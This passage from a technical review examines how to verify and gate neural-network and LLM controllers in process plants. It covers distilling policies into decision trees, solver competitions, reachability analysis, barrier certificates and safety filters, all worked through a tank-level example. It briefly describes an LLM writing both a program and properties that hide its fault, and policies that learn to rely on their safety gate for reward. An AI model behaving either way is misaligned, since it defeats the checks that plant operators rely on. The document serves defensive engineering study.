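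An LLM fits T3 when it writes the program and T2 when it writes the properties. If one LLM does both, it can introduce a fault and also write properties that fail to reveal it, so an assessor should consider the two uses together.

For T2 and T3 tools, the standard calls for documentation and an assessment of how the tool could fail and how much the project relies on it. For T3 tools, it also calls for evidence that the tool meets its specification or, otherwise, measures to control the faults it may introduce. A compiler has a language definition to meet, but no specification gives the correct program for every request to an LLM, so in practice the project has to rely on independent checks of the LLM's output.

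The checking tools also need scrutiny. Salari and colleagues found that Nagini, the verifier they used, could not handle a specification that grouped seven values, and its developers corrected the fault. That fault produced an error message, but one that made the verifier accept a wrong program would be much harder to notice.

### Turning a trained policy into a program

Engineers can also use distillation to complete a neural policy's learning before operation. They train a network as usual, then fit a simpler program to its behaviour. This program is often a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of comparisons.

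Engineers first run the network in a simulator and record its inputs and outputs. An algorithm then fits a decision tree by choosing the comparisons that best reproduce those outputs. The tree's small errors soon take the simulated plant into states that did not occur when the network was in control, so the engineers also run the tree, record the network's outputs for those states, and fit the tree again. They can give more weight to states in which a wrong action has more serious consequences.

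For the vessel, the result might be

```
IF    Level >= 8.0 THEN Inflow := 0;
ELSIF Level >= 7.0 THEN Inflow := 30;
ELSIF Level >= 6.0 THEN Inflow := 60;
ELSE                    Inflow := 100;
END_IF;
```

where inflow is a percentage of the maximum. An engineer can prove in two steps that this program respects the operating limit of 8.5 m. If the level is below 8.0 m, it can rise by at most 0.5 m before the next decision, so it stays below 8.5 m. If it is already between 8.0 and 8.5 m, the inflow is zero and the level can't rise. The proof assumes a correct level reading, a valve that shuts fully and a maximum rise of 0.1 m per minute, but it needs no knowledge of the original network.

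The program is also easy to correct. If the fitted tree had set a 5% inflow above 8.0 m, an engineer could change the 5% to zero without affecting any other line.

The drawback is that the tree controls the level more coarsely than a network can. Suppose full inflow with nothing leaving the vessel raises the level by 0.1 m per minute, and users draw off 45% of the maximum inflow. A network could supply exactly 45% and hold the level steady. The tree can only alternate between 30% and 60%, so the level rises or falls by 0.075 m every 5 minutes and the valve keeps moving. More branches, or a short formula at the end of each branch, would reduce this movement.

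This becomes harder with more inputs. Three measurements with ten bands each can require 1,000 branches. A computer can still check every branch, but an engineer can no longer review the program by reading it. The engineers should compare the tree and the network on the same simulated cases, including start-ups and faults, because the average loss can be small even when the loss in a rare case is large.

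A small tree could fall into ISO/IEC's class I, because engineers can analyse all its parameters after training. It could also run on the PLC itself. But distillation also copies the network's faults, so close agreement with the network is not evidence of safety.

An LLM could do the fitting too. *Trace2ST* (2026) used Claude agents to recover structured text from recorded inputs and outputs. One could in principle apply the same approach to recordings of a neural policy.

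### Which tasks suit a fixed program

Interlocks, alarm logic, start-up sequences and standard control loops are suitable for a language model to write because engineers can state the right behaviour in advance. A learned policy is also suitable for rewriting as a program if a few measurements determine the action and slightly coarser control is acceptable.

When the rules are known, using an LLM to apply them during operation adds risk for little benefit. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether small LLMs could tell when a machine's state made a command unsafe. The best model got 13 of 15 pairs of cases right. A fixed program got all 15, but its rules were also used to define the right answers.

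A fixed program is less suitable when the useful response depends on information that nobody could list beforehand, such as a free-text maintenance note or an unfamiliar combination of faults. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to plan fault recovery during operation, and fixed checks test each plan before it reaches the plant.

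## Proving limits on a neural network controller

Engineers who keep a trained network in operation, instead of replacing it with a fixed program, can still prove limits on what it does if its weights are fixed and its inputs are numbers. They can try to prove that the network's output stays within bounds for a range of inputs, or that the plant stays in a safe region over time under the network's control. Proving one does not prove the other. For example, a network that always raises the vessel's level at 0.1 m per minute stays within an output limit of 0.1 m per minute but eventually overflows the vessel.

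### A network with two neurons

Suppose the vessel's controller is a very small network that sets the rise in level:

```
Rise = ReLU(0.1 − 0.04 × ReLU(L − 6))
```

L is the level in metres, and the rise is in metres per minute. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Each ReLU is one neuron. The controller holds the rise for 5 minutes, and no liquid leaves the vessel.

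Below 6 m, the inner ReLU is zero, so the level rises by 0.5 m before the next decision. From 6 to 8.5 m, neither ReLU changes its input, and

next level = L + 5 × (0.1 − 0.04 × (L − 6)) = 0.8L + 1.7

From 8.0 m the level rises to 8.1 m, and from 8.5 m it does not rise. The result of the formula increases with L, so no level below 8.5 m leads to one above 8.5 m. A level below 6 m leads to at most 6.5 m. The levels up to 8.5 m therefore form an invariant set, which the controlled plant cannot leave once it is inside. The level can't pass 8.5 m between decisions either, because it rises steadily and is highest at the end of each interval.

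A real controller may have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a computer has to do this work.

### Bounding the network's output

Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step of the calculation. For levels from 8.0 to 8.5 m, the inner ReLU gives 2.0 to 2.5, and the calculated rise is 0 to 0.02 m per minute, or at most 0.1 m in 5 minutes. Adding this to the highest level gives a bound of 8.6 m, although the true maximum is 8.5 m. The bound is too high because the 0.1 m rise happens only at 8.0 m, and intervals do not record which rise goes with which level.

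Apart from rounding, interval arithmetic can only make the bound too loose, so any limit it proves is true, though it may fail to prove some true limits. Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. With ten pieces, each 0.05 m wide, the highest bound is 8.51 m. This takes little computation with one input, but splitting each of ten inputs into ten pieces would make ten billion boxes.

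Linear relaxation expresses the bounds as straight-line functions of the inputs. From 8.0 to 8.5 m, it keeps the formula 0.8L + 1.7 intact, so it finds the exact maximum.

The method becomes approximate when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. For levels from 5.5 to 6.5 m, the inner ReLU's input, z = L − 6, runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The ReLU's graph bends at zero, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph. The lower line can be αz, for any α from 0 to 1. The lower line determines the upper bound on the next level, because a larger output from the inner ReLU means a smaller rise. That bound is 7.0 m with α = 0 and 6.9 m, which is exact, with α = 1. The leading tools adjust these slopes automatically.

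If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound divides the problem into cases, either by splitting an input range or by treating a neuron's "off" and "on" states separately. In the example, a split at 6 m leaves two exactly linear cases. The solver sets aside the cases whose bounds prove the limit and divides the others again. It stops when it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the limit, or run out of time. Each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Tight bounds help because they can settle many cases at once.

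### How far the solvers have come

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the regular track. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the average limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 cases, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that used linear relaxation without branching proved only 544.

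In 2025, eight teams took part and the regular track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks. The table gives the 2026 winner's results on four of them.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
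| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The aircraft networks are the closest of these to a plant controller. They have 300 neurons each and advise pilots which way to turn. In the original work, some properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

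A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network, VGG16, but solved fewer than two-thirds of the cases for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover and the kind of arithmetic the network uses. Some of the VGG16 cases change only one pixel of a picture. A plant controller has far fewer inputs, but a useful proof must cover its whole operating range.

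Engineers may also want to prove that a higher level never increases the inflow. This property compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's new specification format can express but the older one could not. Four tools found violations in all 50 cases of this kind that were based on the aircraft networks.

The solvers make mistakes. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties, and the winner had one. The organisers penalise a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may have escaped notice. Running two independently developed solvers would be sensible for a plant. A solver that produces a proof that a small separate program can check would be better still. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

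### Following the plant over time

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible plant states and calculates every state that could follow. The table compares the true range of levels with the range from interval arithmetic for a vessel whose level starts between 6.0 and 7.0 m.

| Time (minutes) | True range (m) | Interval arithmetic (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 to 7.00 | 6.00 to 7.00 |
| 5 | 6.50 to 7.30 | 6.30 to 7.50 |
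| 10 | 6.90 to 7.54 | 6.50 to 7.94 |
| 15 | 7.22 to 7.73 | 6.61 to 8.34 |
| 20 | 7.48 to 7.89 | 6.64 to 8.72 |

The error in each step widens the starting range for the next, so the calculated range grows by a fifth at each decision even though the true range shrinks by a fifth. After 20 minutes, the calculation gives a false alarm.

Reachability tools reduce this error by using shapes that preserve the relationships between quantities. One such shape, a zonotope, describes the starting level as 6.5 + 0.5e, where e can be any number from −1 to 1. The next level is then 0.8 × (6.5 + 0.5e) + 1.7 = 6.9 + 0.4e, which gives exactly 6.5 to 7.3 m. In a reactor, the same e could appear in the formulas for temperature and pressure to show that they rise together. Between the controller's decisions, many tools approximate the plant's motion with polynomials and add a bound on the approximation error.

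A reachability result normally covers only the period analysed. It holds indefinitely if every state the plant could reach at one controller decision lies within the range computed for an earlier decision, because the analysis has already covered everything the plant can do from there.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function that lets engineers prove that a property holds at all future times by checking a single step. A barrier certificate is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or below to a positive value as the plant runs. For the vessel, B = L − 8.5 works. From any level between 6 and 8.5 m, the next value of B is 0.8B, which is still zero or negative, and from lower levels B stays negative. Engineers can also use this kind of condition to screen individual actions during operation.

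A Lyapunov function shows that the plant settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases as the plant runs. When the vessel's level is at or below 8.5 m, V = 8.5 − L is such a function. Above 6 m, V falls by 20% every 5 minutes, so a level that starts at 6.0 m reaches about 8.33 m after an hour. The proof also shows that without an outflow the controller fills the vessel to its operating limit and leaves it there, which is a questionable design.

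The two proofs depend on different assumptions. If users draw off enough liquid to lower the level by 0.05 m per minute, the level settles at 7.25 m, and the Lyapunov proof for 8.5 m no longer applies. The barrier proof still holds, because an outflow can only lower the level.

For larger plants, engineers can train a second network as the certificate and check it with a solver. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into a single network for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cases, proving six certificates valid and six invalid, so a trained certificate is not evidence of safety until someone has checked it.

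Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone with six state variables. Its network has only 275 parameters, yet just two tools solved all 80 cases, and the others proved no properties.

### Closed-loop results

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, includes a category for neural networks controlling simulated plants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The largest plants, an airplane and a quadrotor drone, each had 12 state variables. The properties covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation.

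In 2025, the tools together proved 14 of the 23 benchmark cases and disproved seven. For one of the other two, a pole balanced on a cart, a tool called CORA found a proof after its developers reduced the range of each starting state to 40% of the original. The last, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, remained unsolved. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the manoeuvre's nonlinear speed limit.

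The choice of tool made a large difference. For the quadrotor, CORA found a proof in 30 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. A failed proof may therefore be due to a limitation of the tool rather than a fault in the controller.

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. The competition included two networks for steering a robot around an obstacle, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. A plant owner who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

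The number of decisions a controller makes matters more than the number of seconds analysed, so a process plant that changes slowly is not necessarily easier to verify. The controller for the balanced pole makes 50 decisions a second, or 500 during the 10 seconds analysed, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools failed. The vessel's controller would make 500 decisions in about 42 hours.

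The 12 benchmarks involve cars, aircraft, pendulums, robots and a spacecraft, but no tanks, reactors or columns. A model of a 40-tray distillation column would need 80 state variables if it tracked one composition and the amount of liquid on each tray. Delays add more, because the model must also track material still travelling through the pipes. Engineers could use a simpler model but would then have to bound the error from simplifying it. The results are therefore more encouraging for a single tank than for a column.

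### Errors in the plant model

The proof for the vessel needs only a few lines of algebra, so a faster solver would not improve it. Its conclusion may still not hold if the real vessel differs from the model.

Suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 m low. The controller then acts on L − 0.3, and the next level is 0.8L + 1.76 instead of 0.8L + 1.7. The level settles at 8.8 m, above the operating limit, even though every step of the original proof was correct. The independent trip has its own sensor, so the fault does not affect it, but it would act only if a larger error took the level to 9.0 m.

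Other modelling errors have different effects:

| Difference from the model | Highest level |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 m |
| Pump fills the vessel twice as fast | 8.5 m |
| Level sensor reads 0.3 m low | 8.8 m |
| Closed valve leaks enough to add 0.01 m per minute | Trip acts at 9.0 m |
| Controller freezes just after a decision at 6.0 m | Trip acts at 9.0 m |

Accuracy matters most in the parts of the model that the proof depends on. The stronger pump changes the formula to 0.6L + 3.4, but the rise is still zero at 8.5 m, so the limit holds. A leak too small to notice breaks the proof, because once the level has reached 8.5 m, the leak raises it to 9.0 m in 50 minutes, and only the trip's separate valve can stop it.

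Engineers can include some of these errors in the proof. If they assume the reading can differ from the true level by up to 0.3 m, they can prove a limit of 8.8 m. To restore the limit of 8.5 m, they could adjust the network so that it stops filling at a reading of 8.2 m. They still need evidence from calibration and maintenance that the sensor's error stays within 0.3 m.

Timing assumptions can reverse a verification result. In the 2025 ARCH-COMP, four tools proved that a controller would bring a pendulum into the required range of angles within half a second and keep it there until one second had passed. They modeled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specified. A fifth tool, immrax, could only model a controller that responded continuously, and the same network failed under that assumption.

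In VNN-COMP's drone benchmark, the plant model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the approximation. To extend them to the real drone, someone would have to bound the approximation error and show that the drone remains stable despite it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists current challenges in verifying reinforcement learning, including the need for correct and useful models of the learning environment, the size of the problems, and the limited range of properties that engineers can express for neural networks.

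### Why an LLM supervisor is out of reach

Even a small LLM such as Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. LLMs are also transformers, which are hard to verify at any size. The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

Better solvers may reduce the problem of size, but text input is a more basic problem. Engineers can specify every level from 6.0 to 8.5 m with two numbers, but they cannot define a range of free text this way, because replacing "open" with "closed" reverses the meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it.

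In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The solver checks whether the classification stays the same throughout a box of values that contains several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

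Like other learned controllers, an LLM supervisor has no complete specification that engineers could prove it meets. They can still set limits, such as the setpoint range of 6.0 to 8.0 m, but a one-line program can enforce those without a proof about the LLM.

They can then try to prove that the ordinary control loop keeps the vessel safe for any sequence of setpoints in this range. The proof must cover sequences because repeated setpoint changes can make the level overshoot even if the loop is stable at every fixed setpoint. Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for control systems that include LLMs.

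## Screening actions and falling back to a simpler controller

A program that keeps an LLM's setpoint between 6.0 and 8.0 m is a simple action gate. More complex gates also check the plant's current state, and some switch to a simpler controller.

Training cannot replace a gate that screens the controller's actions. Engineers can train a policy to keep violations, such as exceeding a reactor's maximum temperature, below a set limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that this limit applies to the average over many episodes, so it does not forbid a single violation.

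### Fixed limits and selectors

Suppose a gate caps the rise in the vessel's level at 0.06 m per minute. This cap is right at 8.2 m, because 5 minutes at that rate bring the level to the operating limit of 8.5 m. At 8.4 m, the same cap lets the level reach 8.7 m in the same time, and at 6.0 m it slows filling unnecessarily. ISO/IEC warns that simple output limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it merely imitates the limiter.

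A selector adjusts the cap to the level. A limiting controller calculates the largest acceptable rise, and a MIN selector passes on the lower of this and the learned controller's request:

```
Limit := MAX(0, (8.5 - Level) / 5)
Rise  := MIN(Request, Limit)
```

At 8.2 m, a request for 0.04 passes unchanged and a request for 0.1 is reduced to 0.06. This calculation assumes only that the level rises at the commanded rate. Conventional plants already use such overrides. *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (2023) describes a main controller for discharge pressure alongside limiting controllers that prevent excess pressure and surge, a damaging reversal of flow.

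The order of the selectors matters when two constraints conflict. Suppose the pump needs a minimum flow that raises the level by 0.02 m per minute, but at 8.45 m the level limit allows a rise of only 0.01 m per minute. If the MIN selector for the level comes last, the level rises at the slower rate and stops at 8.5 m. If the MAX selector for the pump comes last, the level reaches 8.55 m. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority.

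*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) puts LLM agents under this kind of logic. Each feedback loop has its own agent, whose prompt includes the loop's setpoint and priority. A separate orchestrator contains the selectors, so fixed rules settle every conflict between constraints, whatever the agents produce. In a four-day scenario for ventilating a dairy barn, the agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card. They acted every 5 minutes and gave a written reason for each action, which operators could keep in a logbook. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried an LLM as the orchestrator, but the fixed rules are easier to justify for safety.

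The selector does not check whether the agents' outputs are sensible. Suppose the vessel level is 8.2 m, the production agent outputs a request for a rise of 0.09 m per minute, and the level agent outputs a limit of 0.08, which is too high. The selector passes 0.08 and the level reaches 8.6 m. It would be safer to calculate the limit with the two-line formula and use an LLM only for the request.

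### Switching to a fallback controller

In a Simplex design, the learned controller runs the plant, and a switching rule transfers control to the fallback controller when necessary to keep the plant safe. ISO/IEC describes the same architecture, with a back-up that does not use AI. The back-up can be an alternative controller or a fail-safe action such as turning off the power.

Suppose the vessel's fallback needs 2 minutes to stop the inflow. At 0.1 m per minute, the level rises another 0.2 m in that time, so the highest allowable switching level is 8.3 m. This assumes that the rule runs in every scan. If it ran only when the learned controller made a decision, the level could rise another 0.5 m before the next check, and the switching level would have to be 7.8 m.

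Engineers need to know how fast the level can rise and how long the fallback takes to stop it. If both figures are right and the fallback works, the level stays within 8.5 m whatever the learned controller does.

A reactor needs a more complicated switching rule. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) simulates a polymerisation reactor with temperature setpoints of 350 and 355 K. The reaction runs away at about 365 K, but the exact temperature depends on the concentrations of monomer and initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The controller has no measurement of the initiator, so a fixed switching temperature could be too high when initiator has built up, and the cooling might no longer stop the reaction. The switching rule would need an estimate of the initiator concentration or a cautious assumption about it.

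If the fallback is a PID loop, its integral term may keep accumulating error while the learned controller is in control, which may cause the loop to open the valve when it takes over. Programmers prevent this by making the idle loop track the actual valve position. They should also set a lower level for returning control to the learned controller, perhaps 8.0 m, so that the two controllers do not alternate around 8.3 m.

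### Shields built from automata

A shield allows only actions that leave a safe action available at the next step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, and software turns it into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
2. The engineer supplies a second automaton that describes, roughly but cautiously, how the plant can respond to each action.
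3. Software combines the two into a game in which the plant may make the worst move its model allows. It removes the unsafe states, then any state from which the plant could force the game into a removed one, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. In operation, the shield permits an action only if it leads to a remaining state whatever the plant does.

Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield computed from the resulting 602-state game forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 could add 6 litres before the valve may close again, which a check covering only the next second would not detect.

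In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues handle plants with continuous measurements by dividing the possible states into small cells. They simulate each action from several points in every cell, record which cells the plant reaches, and solve the game on the cells. The resulting shield is a table of permitted actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates this and compresses the table into a decision tree, which takes less memory.

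A shield can also permit some risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user gives the software a safety property and a probability threshold, and the software calculates the risk of each action. The threshold needs the same scrutiny as the demand rate in a risk analysis, because a small risk at each decision adds up over the 105,120 decisions the vessel's controller makes in a year.

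### Control barrier filters

A control barrier filter limits how quickly the plant may approach a limit. Let h be the remaining distance, 8.5 m minus the level. The discrete barrier rule is

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × present h

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 8.2 m, h is 0.3 m. With γ = 0.5, at least 0.15 m must remain after 5 minutes, so the filter allows a rise of 0.03 m per minute. Further decisions allow levels of 8.35 m, 8.425 m and so on, always halving the distance. With γ = 1, the rule allows 0.06 and is the same as the selector's formula.

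If the requested action breaks the rule, the filter applies the closest action that satisfies it. When there are several valves and limits, it finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem. The filter needs a model that predicts the next state and a barrier function for which an acceptable action always exists. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that finding such a function takes considerable manual effort.

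The filter protects only the limits that someone has encoded. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy with a barrier filter never violated a protected limit in tests on six control tasks, but it did violate limits on speeds and angles that had no barrier. A plant's list of barriers should therefore come from its HAZOP, which may include limits on temperature and pressure as well as level.

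### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter, introduced by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, checks whether the plant can recover after the proposed action. It works like model predictive control but has a different goal:

1. Measure the present state and receive the learned controller's request.
2. Search for a sequence of future actions that respects every limit and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe.
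3. Among these sequences, choose the one whose first action is closest to the request.
4. Apply the first action, store the rest as an emergency plan, and repeat at the next decision.

Suppose a slow valve on the vessel can reduce the rate of rise by only 0.03 m per minute at each decision. At 8.2 m, a rise of 0.06 m per minute passes a check of the next 5 minutes because the level reaches the 8.5 m limit but doesn't exceed it. The valve can then reduce the rise only to 0.03 m per minute, so the level reaches 8.65 m before the inflow stops. The predictive filter checks further ahead and allows a rise of 0.045 m per minute. The level reaches 8.425 m, the rise then falls to 0.015 m per minute, and the inflow stops when the level reaches 8.5 m.

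The plan must end in the required state because it covers only a limited time. Otherwise, the filter could accept a plan that is safe for half an hour but leaves the plant unable to stop before crossing the limit.

The search also takes time. In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023), a form of MPC that allows for disturbances averaged 5.2 seconds per calculation but once took 42, whereas a learned safety filter averaged 0.14 seconds and never exceeded 0.26. The vessel's level can rise by 0.07 m in 42 seconds. A plant could tolerate this rise with a suitable margin, but the program needs a time limit for the search and a default action if the search exceeds it.

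### When no safe action exists

| Design | What engineers must supply | Response when no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A permitted range of commands | None, since it ignores the plant's state |
| Selector | A limiting controller and an order of priority | The constraint with the highest priority wins |
| Simplex | A proven fallback and the states it can recover from | The fallback acts, but without a guarantee |
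| Shield | A cautious plant model with a finite number of states | Nothing to offer, so it needs a separate fallback |
| Barrier filter | A one-step model and a valid barrier function | The optimisation fails, so it needs a separate fallback |
| Predictive filter | A model over many steps and a safe end state | The stored plan, or a search with relaxed limits |

A sound gate keeps the plant in states where a safe action exists, but a disturbance or a manual operation can push it out of them. If an operator fills the vessel to 8.6 m by hand, h is −0.1 m, and the barrier rule with γ = 0.5 requires the level to fall to 8.55 m within 5 minutes. Closing the inlet achieves this only if users draw off enough liquid. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) handles such cases by relaxing the limits just enough for the predictive filter to find a solution and then steering back towards them.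 On the vessel, this means keeping the inlet closed until users draw the level back down to the limit.

Repeating the last accepted action as a fallback may be unsafe if the plant's state has changed. A rise of 0.08 m per minute is acceptable at 7.8 m, because the level reaches 8.2 m. If the gate then rejects the next request and repeats the old one, the level reaches 8.6 m. A gate should therefore check its fallback action too. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reuses the last accepted setpoints for an LLM supervisor. This is less dangerous because the lower-level control loops still respond to the plant, but an old setpoint can also become unsuitable.

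A better fallback leads to a state known to be safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on a simulated car. A filter that used a neural network's estimate of safety reduced violations without eliminating them. The other filter simulated whether the car could still stop. It had no violations because a stationary car was known to be safe. Closing the inlet of a full vessel similarly leads to a safe state. Stopping the feed to a hot reactor does not make it safe, because reactive material remains inside, so the fallback has to keep the cooling running.

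### Results on process benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested filters on a simulated set of four connected water tanks. The proposed commands came from a conventional controller with added errors or from a fixed on-off sequence, so the study did not test a learned policy. Without a filter, 41% of steps violated a limit with a moderate error, and 94% did with a full-strength command for 50 steps. A conventional predictive filter and two learned filters each reduced both figures to zero.

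One learned filter, which keeps the mathematical form of a predictive filter, needed about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.57 million for the conventional filter. But in the moderate-error test, the learned filter's total squared change to the commands was about four times as large. For a plant that acts every 5 minutes, 2.57 million operations are trivial, so the conventional filter seems the better choice if engineers have a good model.

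The learned filter doesn't need a plant model in operation. Yin and colleagues derive a condition that would prove it safe, but checking that condition requires the equations of a linear plant. The condition also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem fully, whereas they found that about ten iterations were enough for good performance.

Brorholt and colleagues' tests included an industrial oil pump that must keep the volume in a storage vessel between two limits while consumption varies. They found no unsafe runs with the shield, which puts the probability of a safe run above 99.9995% with 99% confidence. Building the shield on a grid of 1.1 million cells took between 32 minutes and 5 hours 23 minutes, depending on how many points they simulated in each cell. With a coarser grid, the method classed even the starting state as unsafe.

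This evidence is statistical, because simulations from sample points can miss a dangerous transition. On a simpler bouncing-ball problem, a shield with too few sample points allowed an unsafe run. A rigorous reachability calculation avoided this risk, but took 41 hours instead of 19 minutes.

Adding a shield after training can worsen a policy's performance, because a policy trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later forbids. In a cruise-control task, Brorholt and colleagues' policy had a 39% lower cost when it trained with the shield than when they added the shield afterwards. Training with the shield also gave better results overall. Penalties for violations made the unshielded policies safer but did not guarantee safety.

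The polymerisation study uses a less strict method, which trains a neural network to predict the deviation from the temperature and concentration setpoints, then adjusts each proposed action to reduce the predicted deviation. The network's structure prevents the search for a better action from getting stuck in a false minimum, but it also makes the network less accurate, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. The method can improve control, but it does not check actions against a temperature limit, so it does not guarantee that the reactor stays below 365 K.

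### Errors in the gate's model

Suppose a new pump fills the vessel at twice the rate used in the gate's calculations. At 8.2 m, the selector allows a calculated rise of 0.06 m per minute, but the actual rise is 0.12 m per minute and the level reaches 8.8 m. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 allows a calculated rise of 0.03 m per minute, half the selector's limit, which exactly offsets the doubled flow. The actual rise is then 0.06 m per minute, and the level stops at 8.5 m.

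Making γ smaller does not compensate for a level reading that is too low, so the filter's limit needs the same margin for sensor error as a verified network's limit.

*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a more general remedy. Its safety supervisor searches for the disturbance, within stated bounds, that would do the most harm after the proposed action. It accepts the action only if the plant would still be inside an invariant set calculated for those bounds. Otherwise, the policy retrains immediately, and if it doesn't find a safe action within a set number of attempts, the supervisor takes one from a backup table. ISO/IEC's classification does not allow a controller that can create demands on the trip to learn in the plant, but setting the number of attempts to zero avoids this.

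Sometimes no such invariant set exists, for example when the vessel's valve leaks even when closed and nobody draws off liquid. A more cautious gate only delays the overfill, so the plant needs a drain or a second valve.

A filter with a poor model can make control worse. Yin and colleagues also tested a pole balanced on a cart, with a conventional filter that used a linear model of the nonlinear system. In one tracking test, violations rose from 23% of steps without the filter to 68% with it. At the highest error level, the filter found no feasible action. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short planning horizon, but the linear model may also have contributed. Engineers should compare the plant with and without the filter in a simulator more detailed than the filter's model.

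### Harmful sequences and unnecessary blocking

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, as with the slow valve. Checking that the next state belongs to an invariant set solves this for the encoded limits, because every accepted action leaves another safe one available. Harm that builds up gradually must be tracked with its own variable. For example, if the learned controller opens and closes the valve at alternate decisions, the level may stay within its limits while the valve wears out. The shield for the hot water tank prevents this by recording how long the valve has held its position.

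Longer simulations do not always help. Rosenthal's gate simulates each LLM proposal for 30 minutes, but it could not detect the start of episodes in which the LLM abandoned the product specification, so it intervened only later.

Gates can also block too many actions. In Rosenthal's tests, 534 of 590 interventions occurred because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even good control touched the limit. The same would happen on the vessel if its setpoint were 8.5 m. Moving the setpoint to 8.0 m would prevent most of these interventions without weakening the gate. Relaxing the gate instead would also let through actions that it should block.

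### Policies that lean on the gate

A policy can learn to rely on its gate for safety. Suppose the vessel's policy always requests the maximum inflow, and the selector reduces it when the level is near 8.5 m. The level stays within the limit, so the policy receives a good reward during training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if an unsafe request earns the reward of the corrected action, the policy never has to learn to avoid it. Such a policy performs well while the gate is active but overfills the vessel if someone bypasses the gate for maintenance.

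One remedy is to penalise each corrected request during training. This discourages unsafe requests but does not rule them out, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active afterwards. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a barrier filter during training with a reward for respecting the barrier. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter during operation.

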